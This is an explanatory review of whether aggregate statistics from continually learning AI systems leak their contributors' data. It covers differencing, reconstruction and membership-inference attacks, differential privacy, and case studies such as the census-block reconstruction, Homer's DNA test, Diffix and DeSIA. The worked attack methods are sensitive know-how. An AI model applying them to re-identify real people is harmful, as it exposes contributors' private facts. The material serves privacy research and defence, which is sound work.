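# Do aggregate statistics from continually learning AI systems reveal the data behind them?

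## Aggregates, learning loops and what counts as a leak

An aggregate is a value or text that is computed from many people's records but contains no individual record. Examples include a count, an average, and a paragraph about what a few thousand conversations had in common. The people whose data went into an aggregate are its contributors. How much it reveals about them depends heavily on what else its reader has, such as an earlier version of the same number or private knowledge about a contributor. Some companies that run AI products use aggregates to learn from their users, partly because a total seems impossible to trace back to a person. The draft textbook chapter *What is Aggregate?* (2021) aims to dispel that intuition.

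### The learning loop

A continual learning pipeline collects user data repeatedly and updates its statistics or its model each time. *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models* (Jagielski, Wu and colleagues, 2022) notes that large commercial training platforms, including Amazon SageMaker and Azure Machine Learning, support automatic updates. A day's or a week's worth of new data often triggers an update. For example, a news recommender might update daily and a shopping recommender weekly.

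An aggregate-only learning loop is a pipeline of this sort in which only aggregates leave the protected store of user data. One turn of the loop goes like this.

1. Phones or servers record what people do, in a store that the company's analysts cannot open.
2. A program combines the records of many contributors into an aggregate.
3. The aggregate leaves the store. Somebody reads it or publishes it, or the company uses it to change a model.
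4. The changed product goes back to its users, whose new activity feeds the next turn.

The simplest example is a usage counter. Feldman, McMillan and colleagues (2025), in *Local Pan-Privacy for Federated Analytics*, describe one in which each device records whether an event, such as an app crash, has happened. At the end of the period, the devices run a protocol that counts how many of them had the event at least once. Apple, where they work, runs a related counter for Genmoji, a feature that draws a custom emoji from a typed description. *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* explains that Apple polls the phones of opted-in users on whether they have seen a given fragment of a prompt. A phone sometimes sends the true answer and sometimes a random one, so hundreds of people have to use a term before Apple can discover it. Apple then uses the popular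 prompts to judge changes to its models, and gives "dinosaur in a cowboy hat" as an example of a hard type.

Google trained next-word prediction models for Gboard, its Android keyboard, by federated learning, in which the data stays on users' phones and the phones send back only model updates. An update is a list of small changes that would make the model better at predicting what that phone's owner types. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique, reveals to the server only the sum of many updates, not any single one. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's newer system. Phones now upload encrypted training data, and the training runs on servers inside trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor meant to keep even the machine's operator from seeing the data. Google still calls this federated learning,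 though the data no longer stays on the phone. The operator receives anonymised checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model. In one illustration, a program trains for 1,000 rounds and releases a checkpoint every 10, producing a hundred aggregates from one body of data.

An aggregate can also be prose, such as a summary of many chatbot conversations. Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, built a tool called Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, to produce these summaries. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. Claude summarises each conversation, under instructions to omit private details. A program groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. Claude then writes a title and description for each remaining group, and a final automated check removes descriptions that still contain private information. The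 learning loop here runs through the company's safety systems. Staff used the output to find and ban a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, and to identify where existing safety classifiers flagged too much or too little.

### Who sees the output

The operator, the company running the analytics, sees the most because it handles every release in order. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) built such a system at Google. Their paper, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, treats the operator as a possible attacker that may try to watch or interfere with the processing to learn facts about an individual.

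A company may share aggregates with outside partners before making them public. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models. Each group designed its own study of roughly 250,000 conversations and received categories and percentages, but not the conversations. Anthropic then published the same aggregates for anyone to download.

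The public can also see aggregates that were never published. Jagielski and colleagues point out that companies that update a recommender or a keyboard often push the new model to users' devices. Anyone who queries both the old and new versions can compare two successive aggregates.

### 417, then 418

The simplest way to compare aggregates is differencing, which means subtracting one from another to see what a single person added. Suppose an insurer gives an employer statistics about its employees' health. The employer asks how many employees who joined before December 10 have lupus, and the answer is 417. For those who joined before December 11, the answer is 418. Only one person started work on December 10, so the employer now knows that this person has lupus, although each answer covered more than four hundred people. Had the second answer also been 417, the employer would have learned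 that the new hire does not have lupus, at least according to the insurer's records.

*What is Aggregate?*, the source of this example, uses it to show that hiding small numbers (printing "less than 5" in place of a 1, say) does not help here, because both numbers are large. The employer doesn't need to devise a clever pair of questions either, because a system that reports a running count produces this pair of numbers automatically. A running count leaves slightly more doubt than the two dated questions, because someone else might have left or received a diagnosis overnight, but that doubt shrinks as updates become more frequent.

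Averages behave the same way. Jagielski and colleagues consider the release of a mean μ₀ of the first n − t records, then a mean μ₁ of all n. The mean of the newest t records is (nμ₁ − (n − t)μ₀) / t, which is one person's value when t is 1. If ten employees earn 50,000 on average and eleven earn 51,000, the eleventh earns 61,000. A trained model depends on its data in a much more complicated way than a mean does, but Jagielski and colleagues expected repeated releases of a model to have the same kind of effect, and they built attacks to look for it.

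### What an attacker may be after

In a reconstruction attack, the attacker works out individual records from published aggregates. Dwork, Smith and colleagues, in *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, describe a table in which each row holds one person's identifying facts and one secret bit, such as whether the person has the gene for Alzheimer's disease. The attack succeeds if it gets nearly all the bits right. Each published statistic helps by ruling out some of the possible tables. *What is Aggregate?* gives the example of three males on one census block. If the attacker knows only that nobody is older than 122, there are 317,750 possible sets of ages. Publishing their median age of 30 and mean age of 34 reduces the possibilities to 31.

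Membership inference, which Dwork and colleagues call tracing, means deciding whether a given person's data is in the dataset behind an aggregate. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines it for trained models as a game. A referee trains a model on a random sample of records, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the sample or a fresh one from the same population. The attacker may query the model and has to guess whether the record was in the sample.

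Attribute inference means working out an unknown fact about a known contributor. In the version that *DeSIA* (2025) examines, a data holder publishes a fixed set of statistics, with fewer statistics than people in the table. The attacker knows something about the target, has data from a similar population, and tries to infer the target's value in one sensitive column. The lupus case is an example, since the employer already knew that the new hire was in the insurer's records.

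These categories overlap. Reconstruction amounts to attribute inference on almost everybody at once. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) points out that if the secret bit is whether a person is in the dataset, a reconstruction attack also performs membership inference. The paper also warns against treating reconstruction as the only thing to prevent. An agency that answered every question from the same random half of its records would prevent anyone from reconstructing the whole table, because the other half's secrets would never enter the answers. It could still expose everything about the people in the half it used.

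Membership is often the least harmful thing a dataset can leak. Few people would mind a stranger learning that their typing went into a keyboard model. But some datasets consist entirely of people who share something they would rather keep private, so confirming that someone is in the dataset reveals the sensitive fact. Dwork and colleagues mention participants in a drug trial and patients of an abortion clinic. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, add people with HIV or cancer and people in addiction treatment. A group of chatbot conversations on a sensitive subject can carry the same risk. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) lists, among the harms to guard against, proof that a named person discussed their bankruptcy with Claude.

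Jebreel and colleagues nonetheless doubt that membership inference is much of a threat in general. If a dataset covers a whole population, as a census does, everyone already knows who is in it. If it covers only part of a population, an attacker who matches a few known facts to a record cannot be sure that the record belongs to the target and not to someone similar. This is a fair objection to claims about attributes, but it is weaker for the clinic's patients, because the fact they want to keep secret is that they are on the list.

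### Facts about people, and facts about a person

Someone can deduce a sensitive fact about a person from an aggregate even if the aggregate leaked nothing. Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021) use smoking as an example in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*. Medical research has established that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who hears that Mr. S, aged 40, is a smoker can conclude that his risk of cancer is high. Mr. S might prefer that people did not draw that conclusion, but researchers established the link before he was born, so they cannot have taken it from his records.

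The two situations differ in whether the same conclusion would follow if the person's data were left out. Studies without Mr. S would still show that smoking causes cancer. But if the insurer's records left out the new hire, the second count would drop to 417 and the employer would not make its discovery.

This leave-one-out comparison matters when judging attacks, because an attack can look impressive even when a statistician could have guessed as well without it. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) compared several attacks on trained models with imputation, a routine way to fill in missing values using patterns in similar data. Imputation was more accurate than three of the attacks and about as accurate as a fourth. If an attack guesses people's diagnoses with 80% accuracy, but someone who had never seen the dataset could do the same, the attack has shown nothing about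 the dataset's contributors.

Some people would also count it as a leak when a model exposes facts about the wider population, including people who never contributed. *SoK* (2022), a survey of how researchers define privacy attacks on machine learning, calls it debatable whether such a model poses a privacy risk. A smoker who pays more for life insurance may not care whose records the insurer relied on. Still, the leave-one-out comparison isolates what a person lost by contributing, which is the part a company can promise to limit when it asks for their data.

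### Differential privacy

Differential privacy turns the comparison into a mathematical limit. Let M be a program that computes an aggregate with some randomness in it. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and let S be any set of possible outputs. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

D and D′ can swap places, so the limit holds in both directions. Feldman and colleagues also give a common looser version, which adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side. The number ε (epsilon), or privacy budget, sets how strict the limit is. At ε = 0, the output cannot depend on anybody's data, so it is useless. At ε = 0.1, one person's data can make an outcome at most about 11% more likely. At 1 the maximum factor is about 2.7, and at 10 it is more than 22,000, so the guarantee is very weak.

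For a count, the standard method is to add random noise from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. With scale 1/ε, the probability density of an error x is proportional to e^(−ε|x|). One person can change the true count by at most 1, so the density at any published number changes by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires.

Suppose the insurer does this with ε = 0.5. The typical error is then about 2, and the employer might see 419 one day and 416 the next. If it had put the odds that the new hire has lupus at 1 to 1,000, no such pair of numbers could push them past about 1.65 to 1,000. Anybody who merely wants to know how common lupus is among the staff loses almost nothing. (Each later count that includes the same person adds to the privacy loss, an effect that researchers call composition.)

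Dwork and colleagues observe that differential privacy prevents membership inference by definition and also protects against reconstruction, while still letting analysts find correlations like the one between smoking and cancer. The strength of this protection in a given product depends on ε. Some aggregates are also harder to add noise to than counts. Tamkin and colleagues found formal guarantees difficult to apply to Clio's rich text descriptions, so they relied on layers of filtering and measured how much private information got through.

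### How to score an attack

Where there is no proof, people test a system by attacking it, and the result depends heavily on how they score the attack. The obvious score for membership inference is accuracy, or how often the attacker guesses right when half the records are members. Carlini and colleagues show that accuracy can be badly misleading. One attack might always be right about a known 0.1% of users and guess at random about the rest, while another is right 50.05% of the time about everybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first reliably exposes one user in a thousand, while the second is useless in practice.

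Carlini and colleagues suggest measuring how many contributors an attack identifies when it is allowed very few false accusations. They would report the true positive rate (the share of contributors correctly flagged) at a false positive rate (the share of non-contributors wrongly flagged) of, for example, 0.1%. One simple attack flags a record when the model's error on it is low, because models tend to do best on data they trained on. Against an image classifier, this attack was 60% accurate overall, but it identified no contributors at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Of the 1% of records it rated most likely to be in the training data, only 48% were.

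Jebreel and colleagues think even this standard is too generous to attackers, because contributors are usually a small minority of the people an attacker might test. They prefer precision, the share of flagged people who really are contributors. If p is the proportion of contributors among the people tested, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates,

precision = p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR)

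An attack might identify 1% of contributors and wrongly flag 0.1% of non-contributors. If one person in ten is a contributor, only about 53% of the people it flags are contributors. Jebreel and colleagues ask for 95% under those conditions, which would require the attack to identify about 17% of contributors.

Carlini and colleagues chose their measure partly because p is often unknown, and p also varies with the attacker. Someone running through names from a phone book starts with a low p. A former spouse who already half suspects that a particular person attended the clinic starts with a p of 50%, and if the same attack flags that person, it is right ten times out of eleven.

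## Proofs that too many accurate statistics give the data away

A line of mathematical work that began in 2003 proves that if a data holder publishes enough statistics with enough accuracy, an attacker can recover most of the records behind them. This holds whatever method produced the statistics, whereas the results of a test attack apply only to the system attacked.

This line of proofs began with Dinur and Nissim's *Revealing information while preserving privacy* (2003). They treat a database as n people with one secret bit each, such as 1 for a diagnosis and 0 for none. An attacker asks how many people in some subset have a 1, and the data holder replies with the true count plus an error of at most E. In the version in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, the attacker already knows everybody's other details, such as age and postcode, and uses those instead of names to define the subsets.

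### Asking about every subset

Suppose first that the attacker gets a count for every possible subset. The attacker can then go through every possible list of n bits and keep each one whose counts would all be within E of the published ones. The true list always passes, so at least one list remains, and any remaining list is wrong about at most 4E people.

The proof starts with a surviving candidate and the people who really have a 1 but to whom the candidate gives a 0. The data holder has published a count for this subset. The true count is the size of the subset, and the candidate's count is zero. Both are within E of the published number, so the subset has at most 2E members. The same argument shows that at most 2E people are wrongly given a 1, so the candidate is wrong about at most 4E people. The attacker doesn't need to know which subset this is, because the replies cover all of them.

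With 1,000 people and counts that are off by up to 50, the attacker gets at least 800 bits right, compared with about 500 from random guessing. *What is Aggregate?* concludes that data holders who want to keep attackers below 60% accuracy must let some answer be off by at least a tenth of the number of people. So nobody can build a protected table that accurately answers whatever questions people later think of.

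As a practical threat this is far-fetched. A thousand people have 2^1000 subsets, a number with 302 digits.

### Asking about n random subsets

Dinur and Nissim's other attack needs only a modest multiple of n questions, but the answers must be more accurate. In the textbook chapter's version, the attacker gets counts for 20n random subsets, and every surviving candidate is almost certainly wrong about at most 256E² people. That bound is a small share of n only if E is well below √n.

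To see why it works, suppose a candidate is wrong about m people. On a random subset, its count differs from the true one by the number of false 0s in the subset minus the number of false 1s. Each of the m people is in the subset with a one in two chance, independently of the others, so the difference is typically on the order of √m. If √m is many times larger than E, each question has at least a one in ten chance of ruling the candidate out. The chance that all 20n questions fail to do so is at most 0.9^(20n), which is less than 1 in 4^n. Since there are only 2^n candidates, the chance that any such candidate survives is below 1 in 2^n.

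That still leaves 2^n candidates to search. The attacker can avoid this search by letting each unknown bit be any fraction between 0 and 1, finding fractions that fit the published counts, and rounding each to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. Finding the fractions is a linear program, a standard kind of problem that computers solve quickly even with many unknowns. The guarantee on the number of errors is only slightly weaker than with the full search.

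Cynthia Dwork and Sergey Yekhanin later found a better set of questions, described in the survey by Dwork and colleagues. The attacker needs about 2n counts, chosen so that one fast matrix multiplication can undo them. If each count is within E of the truth, the attacker gets at most 16E² people wrong. For a million people, two million counts with errors of up to 10 reveal all but at most 1,600 of the secrets. Even with errors of up to 76, the attacker recovers more than 90%.

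### How much noise is √n?

An error of 76 on a count of about half a million is smaller than the error statisticians already accept. If the million people are a random sample from a larger population, chance alone moves such a count by about 500. Noise too small for any analyst to care about is therefore too small to stop this attack once the counts outnumber the people.

The noise an attacker can tolerate grows slowly with the number of published counts. By a theorem in the survey, the tolerable error with m random questions about n people is proportional to √(n log(m/n)). For a million people, going from two million counts to a trillion raises the tolerable error by a factor of about 4.5. It can't be much higher than this, because answering from a random half of the records already prevents reconstruction and causes errors only slightly above √n.

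*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) cautions that Dinur and Nissim's theory assumes the error never exceeds a fixed bound, and that the theory does not imply every database has a unique reconstruction. Both points are right, but the first matters less than it seems to, because later versions of the attack work efficiently as long as at least three quarters of the answers have small error, however large the errors in the rest. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) uses this kind of robust decoding to prove a limit on how accurately anyone can privately track the number of distinct items in changing data, even when the count at each time step only has to be accurate on its own.

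A second, stronger caution is that the attack needs counts of many different subsets that cut across one another. Three counts about a million people are consistent with an enormous number of possible databases, and so are a million copies of the same count. Random subsets work, and so do ordinary cross-tabulations, such as the number of people with blue eyes, brown hair and an August birthday, provided that the published cells somewhat outnumber the people. Simple histograms and questions of the form "how many are below this value?" are much safer, and a data holder can protect them with noise far below √n. A running total is a question of this sort and has its own lower bounds.

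The attack works for every possible list of secret bits, including one filled in by tossing coins. This rules out the objection that the attack is just imputation, because coin tosses have no pattern for a statistician to exploit.

### Seven people on one block

The proofs above deal with large databases and noisy counts. When the groups are small and the statistics are exact, a few statistics are enough to reveal the data, even to an attacker who knows nothing about the people beforehand. Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale (2018), in *Understanding Database Reconstruction Attacks on Public Data*, give an example from their work at the US Census Bureau. In the example, which has only two races and two sexes, a fictional statistical agency publishes these figures for a fictional block.

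| Group | People | Median age | Mean age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 7 | 30 | 38 |
| Female | 4 | 30 | 33.5 |
| Male | 3 | 30 | 44 |
| Black | 4 | 51 | 48.5 |
| White | 3 | 24 | 24 |
| Married adults | 4 | 51 | 54 |
| Black female | 3 | 36 | 36.7 |

The agency withholds any row that covers only one or two people, so it leaves out the rows for black males, white males, white females, single adults and several age bands. A reader can work out the missing rows by hand.

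1. The ages of the four black residents add up to 4 × 48.5 = 194. Those of the three black females add up to 110. The fourth black resident is therefore a male aged 84.
2. The three males' ages add up to 132, which leaves 48 for the other two. The median male is 30, so they are 30 and 18, and both are white.
3. The three white residents' ages add up to 72, so the remaining one, a female, is 24.
4. The median black female is 36, so the other two have ages that add up to 74. The median of all four black residents is 51, halfway between 36 and the next age up, which must be 66. The youngest is 8.
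5. The agency counts nobody under 15 as married. The other six residents' ages add up to 258 and the four married ones' to 216, so the two single adults' ages add up to 42. Only 18 and 24 fit.

The first step, plain differencing, exposes the one black male whose row the agency had withheld. None of the steps used the rows for everyone or for females.

A computer can do the same for bigger tables. Garfinkel and his co-authors turned the table into 164 constraints on 28 unknowns (each person's age, sex, race and marital status). The withheld rows also supplied constraints, since a blank means the row covers at most two people. A free solver found the solution in about two seconds on a 2013 laptop and confirmed that it was the only one.

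Withholding more rows helps less than one might hope. Without the row for black females there are two solutions. Without the rows for both males and females there are eight, but four of the seven people appear in all eight, so their records are still certain. A real agency may also alter its data before publishing, and the block has no such protection. (The Census Bureau went on to attack its own 2010 tables, which did have some.)

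None of the seven records includes a name. An attacker who learns that a married black man of 84 lives on the block has to identify him from another source. A neighbour may already know who he is, but would then learn only the details they couldn't see for themselves. The survey by Dwork and colleagues calls the missing name "scant comfort", because the attacker may be able to supply it later. Whether the attacker can do so depends on the data. Age, sex and race are easy to match to a person, while a reconstructed list of somebody's typing habits may never be matched to anyone.

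### Detecting membership through heavy noise

Once the errors are well above √n, efficient reconstruction fails, but membership inference can still succeed if each person's record is long enough. Interest in membership inference began with a 2008 demonstration on genetic studies, which often published the frequencies of many genetic variants among patients with a disease. Someone who had a person's DNA could use those frequencies to tell whether that person was among the patients. Sankararaman, Obozinski and colleagues, in *Genomic privacy and limits of individual detection in a pool*, then analysed how powerful such tests can be, so that researchers would know how many variants they could safely publish.

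Those analyses assumed exact frequencies. Dwork, Smith and colleagues, in *Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts* (2015), showed that a very simple test survives a great deal of noise. Each person has d yes-or-no attributes, coded as +1 and −1, and the data holder publishes a noisy average q_j for each attribute j. The attacker holds the target's attributes y and those of one random stranger z from the same population, and computes

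⟨y, q⟩ − ⟨z, q⟩ = Σ_j (y_j − z_j) · q_j

The attacker concludes that the target contributed if the result is above √(8d ln(1/δ)), where δ is the false positive rate the attacker will accept.

The sum compares how closely the averages match the target with how closely they match a stranger. Every contributor has pulled each average towards their own value by about 1/n. The pull is tiny, but it goes the right way on every attribute, so over d attributes it adds up to something proportional to d/n. Chance resemblances go both ways and mostly cancel, so they add up only to something proportional to √d. The signal therefore exceeds the chance variation by a factor of roughly

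(d/n) / √d = √d / n

Quadrupling the number of attributes (d) doubles the test's sensitivity, and doubling the number of contributors (n) halves it. The test starts to work when d reaches about n².

An attacker who knows the population better needs far fewer attributes. The attacker can average the attributes of many strangers to estimate what each q_j would have been without this dataset. Subtracting that estimate removes most of the chance resemblance. If the published averages are within α of the truth, the remaining resemblance is of order α√d, and the attacker needs only about α²n² attributes. The table below ignores constants and logarithms.

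| Published averages | Strangers needed | Attributes needed | For 1,000 contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very rough | 1 | n² | 1,000,000 |
| Within α = 0.1 | 1/α² | α²n² | 10,000 |
| Exact | n | n | 1,000 |

The survey gives a tolerable average error of 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. An error that large would make the averages useless for most purposes.

The test is guaranteed to catch some contributors, but not any particular one. If the published averages are very rough, it is guaranteed to catch at least one person. If they are within α of the true values, that rises to about 1/α² people, or roughly 100 when α is 0.1. No attack can do much better against every data holder, because a data holder could publish exact averages for a random subsample of about that size, which would be just as accurate and would expose nobody outside it. If the data holder instead adds noise to the true averages,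 which is more common, the test catches nearly every contributor once d reaches about n².

Some contributors are also easier to detect than others. *Some Targets Are Harder to Identify than Others* (2024) studies the best possible test for whether a person's data went into an exact average. The test is a similar sum that also corrects for how much each attribute varies and how the attributes correlate. Rare traits get a large weight, so people with unusual combinations of traits are easier to detect.

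Earlier proofs of this kind used fingerprinting codes, which cryptographers invented to catch pirates. A distributor hides a different code in each copy of a film, designed so that even if several buyers blend their copies, the result still incriminates at least one of them. A published list of averages is a blend of its contributors' records in much the same way. With these codes, Bun, Ullman and Vadhan (2013), in *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy*, proved that a data holder who wants to answer any large set Q of counting questions to within a fraction α, with differential privacy, needs at least about

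n ≈ √d · log|Q| / (α²ε)

people, again ignoring smaller factors. Halving the error takes four times as many people. The number of questions enters only through its logarithm, so if each person's record is short, a careful method can answer a huge number of questions about a large population.

The 2015 attack assumes that attributes are independent of one another, which isn't true of real data such as neighbouring genetic variants or the words in one person's messages. It also assumes that the data holder is uncertain of the population's true averages, since otherwise they could publish those without using the contributors' data. The false positive rate is not guaranteed if the stranger comes from a different population than the target. The attacker must also already have the target's record, so the attack can reveal only that the target is in the dataset.

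### A loop that publishes k statistics for T rounds

A learning loop that publishes k statistics in each of T rounds publishes kT in total, and an attacker can use all of them. Suppose a company publishes 100 counts a day about the same n = 10,000 subscribers, each rounded to the nearest ten. By day 200 it has published 20,000 counts, or 2n. The rounding error is at most 5, so if those counts happened to be the ones used in Dwork and Yekhanin's attack, the attacker would get at most 16 × 5² = 400 subscribers wrong and at least 9,600 right, far more than a single day's counts would allow.

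The main weakness of the comparison is that a dashboard's figures probably won't be those counts. A dashboard tends to show the same hundred figures every day. If nothing changes, an attacker learns nothing new from a repeated exact count, but can average out the noise if each copy has fresh noise. Averaging 365 copies of a count with a typical error of 50 reduces the error to about 2.6. If people join and leave, the same figure covers a slightly different group each day, which gives the attacker new equations. If the secrets also change from day to day, there are new unknowns as well. *Reconstruction Limits for Repeated Differentially Private Aggregates* (2026) studies repeated releases that share a fixed privacy budget, so each release gets noisier as the number of releases grows. How much an attacker can reconstruct then depends on the geometry of the questions, which is roughly how many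 of them are really different and by how much.

Having more subscribers also helps protect the data. With ten million subscribers, 100 counts a day would take more than 500 years to reach 2n. Dwork and Nissim, in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases*, noted in 2004 that as databases grow, it becomes realistic to allow far fewer questions than there are people, so modest noise is enough. But n is the number of people the counts are about, and an attacker can pick a small group. If all 100 daily counts are about the 500 subscribers in one town, the total reaches 2n in ten days.

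The same arithmetic gives the amount of noise that would be enough. Suppose that one person can change each count by at most 1, and that the data holder adds independent bell-curve noise with standard deviation s to every count. The survey's bound on the total privacy loss ρ, which belongs to a close relative of differential privacy, then becomes

ρ = kT / (2s²)

At ρ = 0.01, nobody who sees all the counts can guess whether a given person's data was used and be right more than 53% of the time both when it was and when it wasn't. Publishing 100 counts a day for a year makes kT = 36,500, so s has to be about 1,350. That much noise would ruin any count of 10,000 subscribers, but for ten million subscribers it is about 0.01% of the total, which hardly anyone would notice. The required noise doesn't depend on n, so a large population protects people mainly because its counts are still useful with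 the noise added. If a company with ten million subscribers publishes exact counts, the 53% limit is not guaranteed.

In federated learning, k can be very large because a summed model update contains one number for each adjustable parameter of the model. If 1,000 phones contribute to an update of a model with a million parameters, a single round releases a million numbers, or n². The 2015 proof covers real-valued data as well as yes-or-no attributes, but it assumes that the values are independent, and the parts of a model update are strongly related. The attacker would also need to know or guess the update that the target's phone sent. The theorem therefore gives a reason to worry about such sums, but experiments are needed to show whether an attack on a trained model works in practice.

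## Attack experiments on a single published set of statistics

Experiments can test attacks on real data, without the assumptions that the proofs need. Researchers take a dataset whose contents they know, compute the statistics an organisation might publish, run the attack on them, and check its guesses against the data. The simplest experiments use a single release, so the attacker has no earlier or later version to subtract from it.

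### Forty-one people in one tube

*Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) drew attention to membership inference. The work grew out of a forensic problem, how to tell whether a suspect's DNA is present on a surface that holds DNA from many people. The researchers mixed equal amounts of DNA from 41 people in one pool and from 47 in another, then measured each pool at about 500,000 places where human DNA commonly varies. This gave them a list of frequencies much like those in published genetic studies.

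The attacker needs the target's own genome and the frequencies in a reference group of similar ancestry. For each variant j, the test computes

D_j = |y_j − r_j| − |y_j − m_j|

Here y_j is the target's own frequency (0, 0.5 or 1, since people carry two copies), r_j is the reference group's and m_j is the pool's. If D_j is positive, the target's frequency is closer to the pool's than to the reference group's. Suppose half the copies in the population have some variant, and both of the target's copies do. A pool of 100 people that includes the target has an expected frequency of 50.5%, so D_j is about 0.5 − 0.495 = 0.005. Chance moves the pool's frequency by about 0.035, seven times as much, so the target can be detected only by summing D_j over all 500,000 variants.

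The test found every member of both pools and flagged nobody else. It separated members from outsiders just as well with only 50,000 variants. When the same groups supplied only 5% of the DNA in a larger mixture, or about 0.1% per person, the test still found every member. The attacker may not need the target's own DNA, because in mixtures of two people, the genome of a contributor's mother or father also scored as present.

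The false positive rate is less certain. Homer and colleagues had fewer than 50 outsiders to test against each pool, so the true rate could be several per cent even though they found no false positives. Those outsiders also served as the reference group, so each person's genome shifted the reference frequencies slightly towards their own. This made them look less like members than someone in neither group would.

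Homer and colleagues tested their attack on physical mixtures of DNA, not on a published study. They reasoned that laboratory noise makes a mixture a harder target than a table of frequencies, and concluded that publishing such tables does not hide who took part.

### Closing the data, then reopening it

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds much of this research. On August 25, 2008, four days before the paper was published, it took the aggregate results of individual studies off its public databases, according to a fact sheet from NIH (2008). Scientists could still get the data, but they had to apply and promise to keep it confidential. The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium in England and the Broad Institute in Boston also withdrew their aggregate results.

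This had a drawback, because doctors and researchers use these tables. The tables help people judge whether a variant found in a genetic test is likely to cause disease, according to *GSR update FAQs* from NHGRI, the genome institute within NIH. In November 2018, NIH (2018) announced that it would again allow unrestricted access to summary results from most of the studies it supports. NIH's *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* (2018) cites large potential benefits and a low risk to participants as the reasons. NIH kept extra protection for some studies, such as those of geographically isolated populations or of rare or stigmatising traits. A draft policy from NIH (2025) goes further and gives genomic summary results as an example of data that "typically should not be controlled".

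Homer's test still worked, but NIH no longer thought the risk was large enough to justify restricting access to the tables. It made exceptions for the studies in which being identified as a participant would do the most harm.

### Diffix and the choice of questions

An attacker with a published table is limited to the statistics in it, but a query system answers questions that the attacker chooses. Diffix is a commercial query system built to resist reconstruction. Analysts send it counting questions about a protected database and get back noisy answers. The noise is "sticky", meaning that the same question always gets the same noise, so nobody can remove it by repeating a question and averaging the answers.

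Researchers have nevertheless broken Diffix in several ways, which *Automated Privacy Risk Estimation of Limited Fixed Aggregate Statistics* (Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye, 2026) briefly surveys. Cohen and Nissim, and separately Joseph and colleagues, based reconstruction attacks on Dinur and Nissim's method. Gadotti and colleagues inferred people's attributes from the structure of the sticky noise that was meant to protect them. Cretu and colleagues then automated the search for sets of questions that extract private data from query systems, and their program outperformed the best attacks designed by hand. TableBuilder, the Australian Bureau of Statistics' tool for census data, also proved vulnerable to attacks on its noise.

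The theory predicted this, since a query system lets the attacker request the counts of overlapping groups that Dinur and Nissim's attack needs. A company dashboard with filters that users can combine freely has the same weakness, but one that shows a fixed set of charts does not.

### One count for every four people

The preprint *DeSIA* first described Mao and colleagues' own attack, which performs attribute inference on fixed tables with too few numbers to reconstruct the whole dataset.

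The data came from a demonstration file, with one record per person, that the US Census Bureau released in 2020. Mao and colleagues treated these records as the truth. They picked ten census blocks with more than 4,540 residents each and used a random tenth of each block, at least 454 people, as the dataset to protect. They then published about one count for every four people, drawn at random from 15 standard census tables, such as sex by age or Hispanic origin by race. The attacker knows the target's age, sex and race, and that nobody else in the dataset has the same combination. The attacker also has the other nine tenths of the block to learn from, and wants to know whether the target is Hispanic.

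DeSIA first checks whether the tables alone determine the target's value. It treats the number of people with each possible combination of attributes as an unknown, and each published count as an equation. A solver finds one dataset that fits all the equations, and the attack reads the target's value from it. The attack then forbids that value and runs the solver again. If no dataset fits this time, the value is certain. For example, if the target is a man of 32 and a table shows no Hispanic men aged 30 to 34, he cannot be Hispanic.

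Usually both values remain possible, and DeSIA estimates which is more likely. Suppose the tables show that the target is one of four women aged 50 to 54, and that three of the four are Hispanic. If nothing else distinguishes the four, the odds that she is Hispanic are 3 to 1. Another overlapping table might shift those odds. DeSIA combines all this evidence in the following steps.

1. It builds 20,000 imitation datasets. Each contains the target and a random selection of other people from the attacker's own data.
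2. It sets everyone's Hispanic status in each imitation by a coin toss, including the target's.
3. It computes the published set of counts for each imitation.
4. It trains a simple statistical model (a logistic regression) to predict the target's status from those counts.
5. It gives the model the real counts and takes its prediction.

Mao and colleagues also set each person's Hispanic status in the real data by coin toss before computing the counts, which rules out imputation. This was necessary because, with the original values, a standard model that saw no counts from the protected dataset guessed who was Hispanic almost perfectly.

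The AUC measures an attack's average performance. It is the chance that the attack gives a higher score to a random person who has the attribute than to a random person who does not, so guessing gives 0.5. DeSIA reached an AUC of 0.75, while the best attack based on reconstructing the whole table reached 0.64.

DeSIA did much better on some people than on others. It correctly identified 14% of those who had the attribute while wrongly attributing it to only 0.1% of those who did not. A coin toss had given the attribute to half the dataset, so about 99% of the people DeSIA flagged had it. None of the reconstruction attacks could reliably identify anyone at that false positive rate. Part of DeSIA's success came from people whose value the tables fully determined. When Mao and colleagues left them out, the true positive rate was 6% and the AUC was 0.67, so the statistical half of the attack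 also identifies some people with near certainty.

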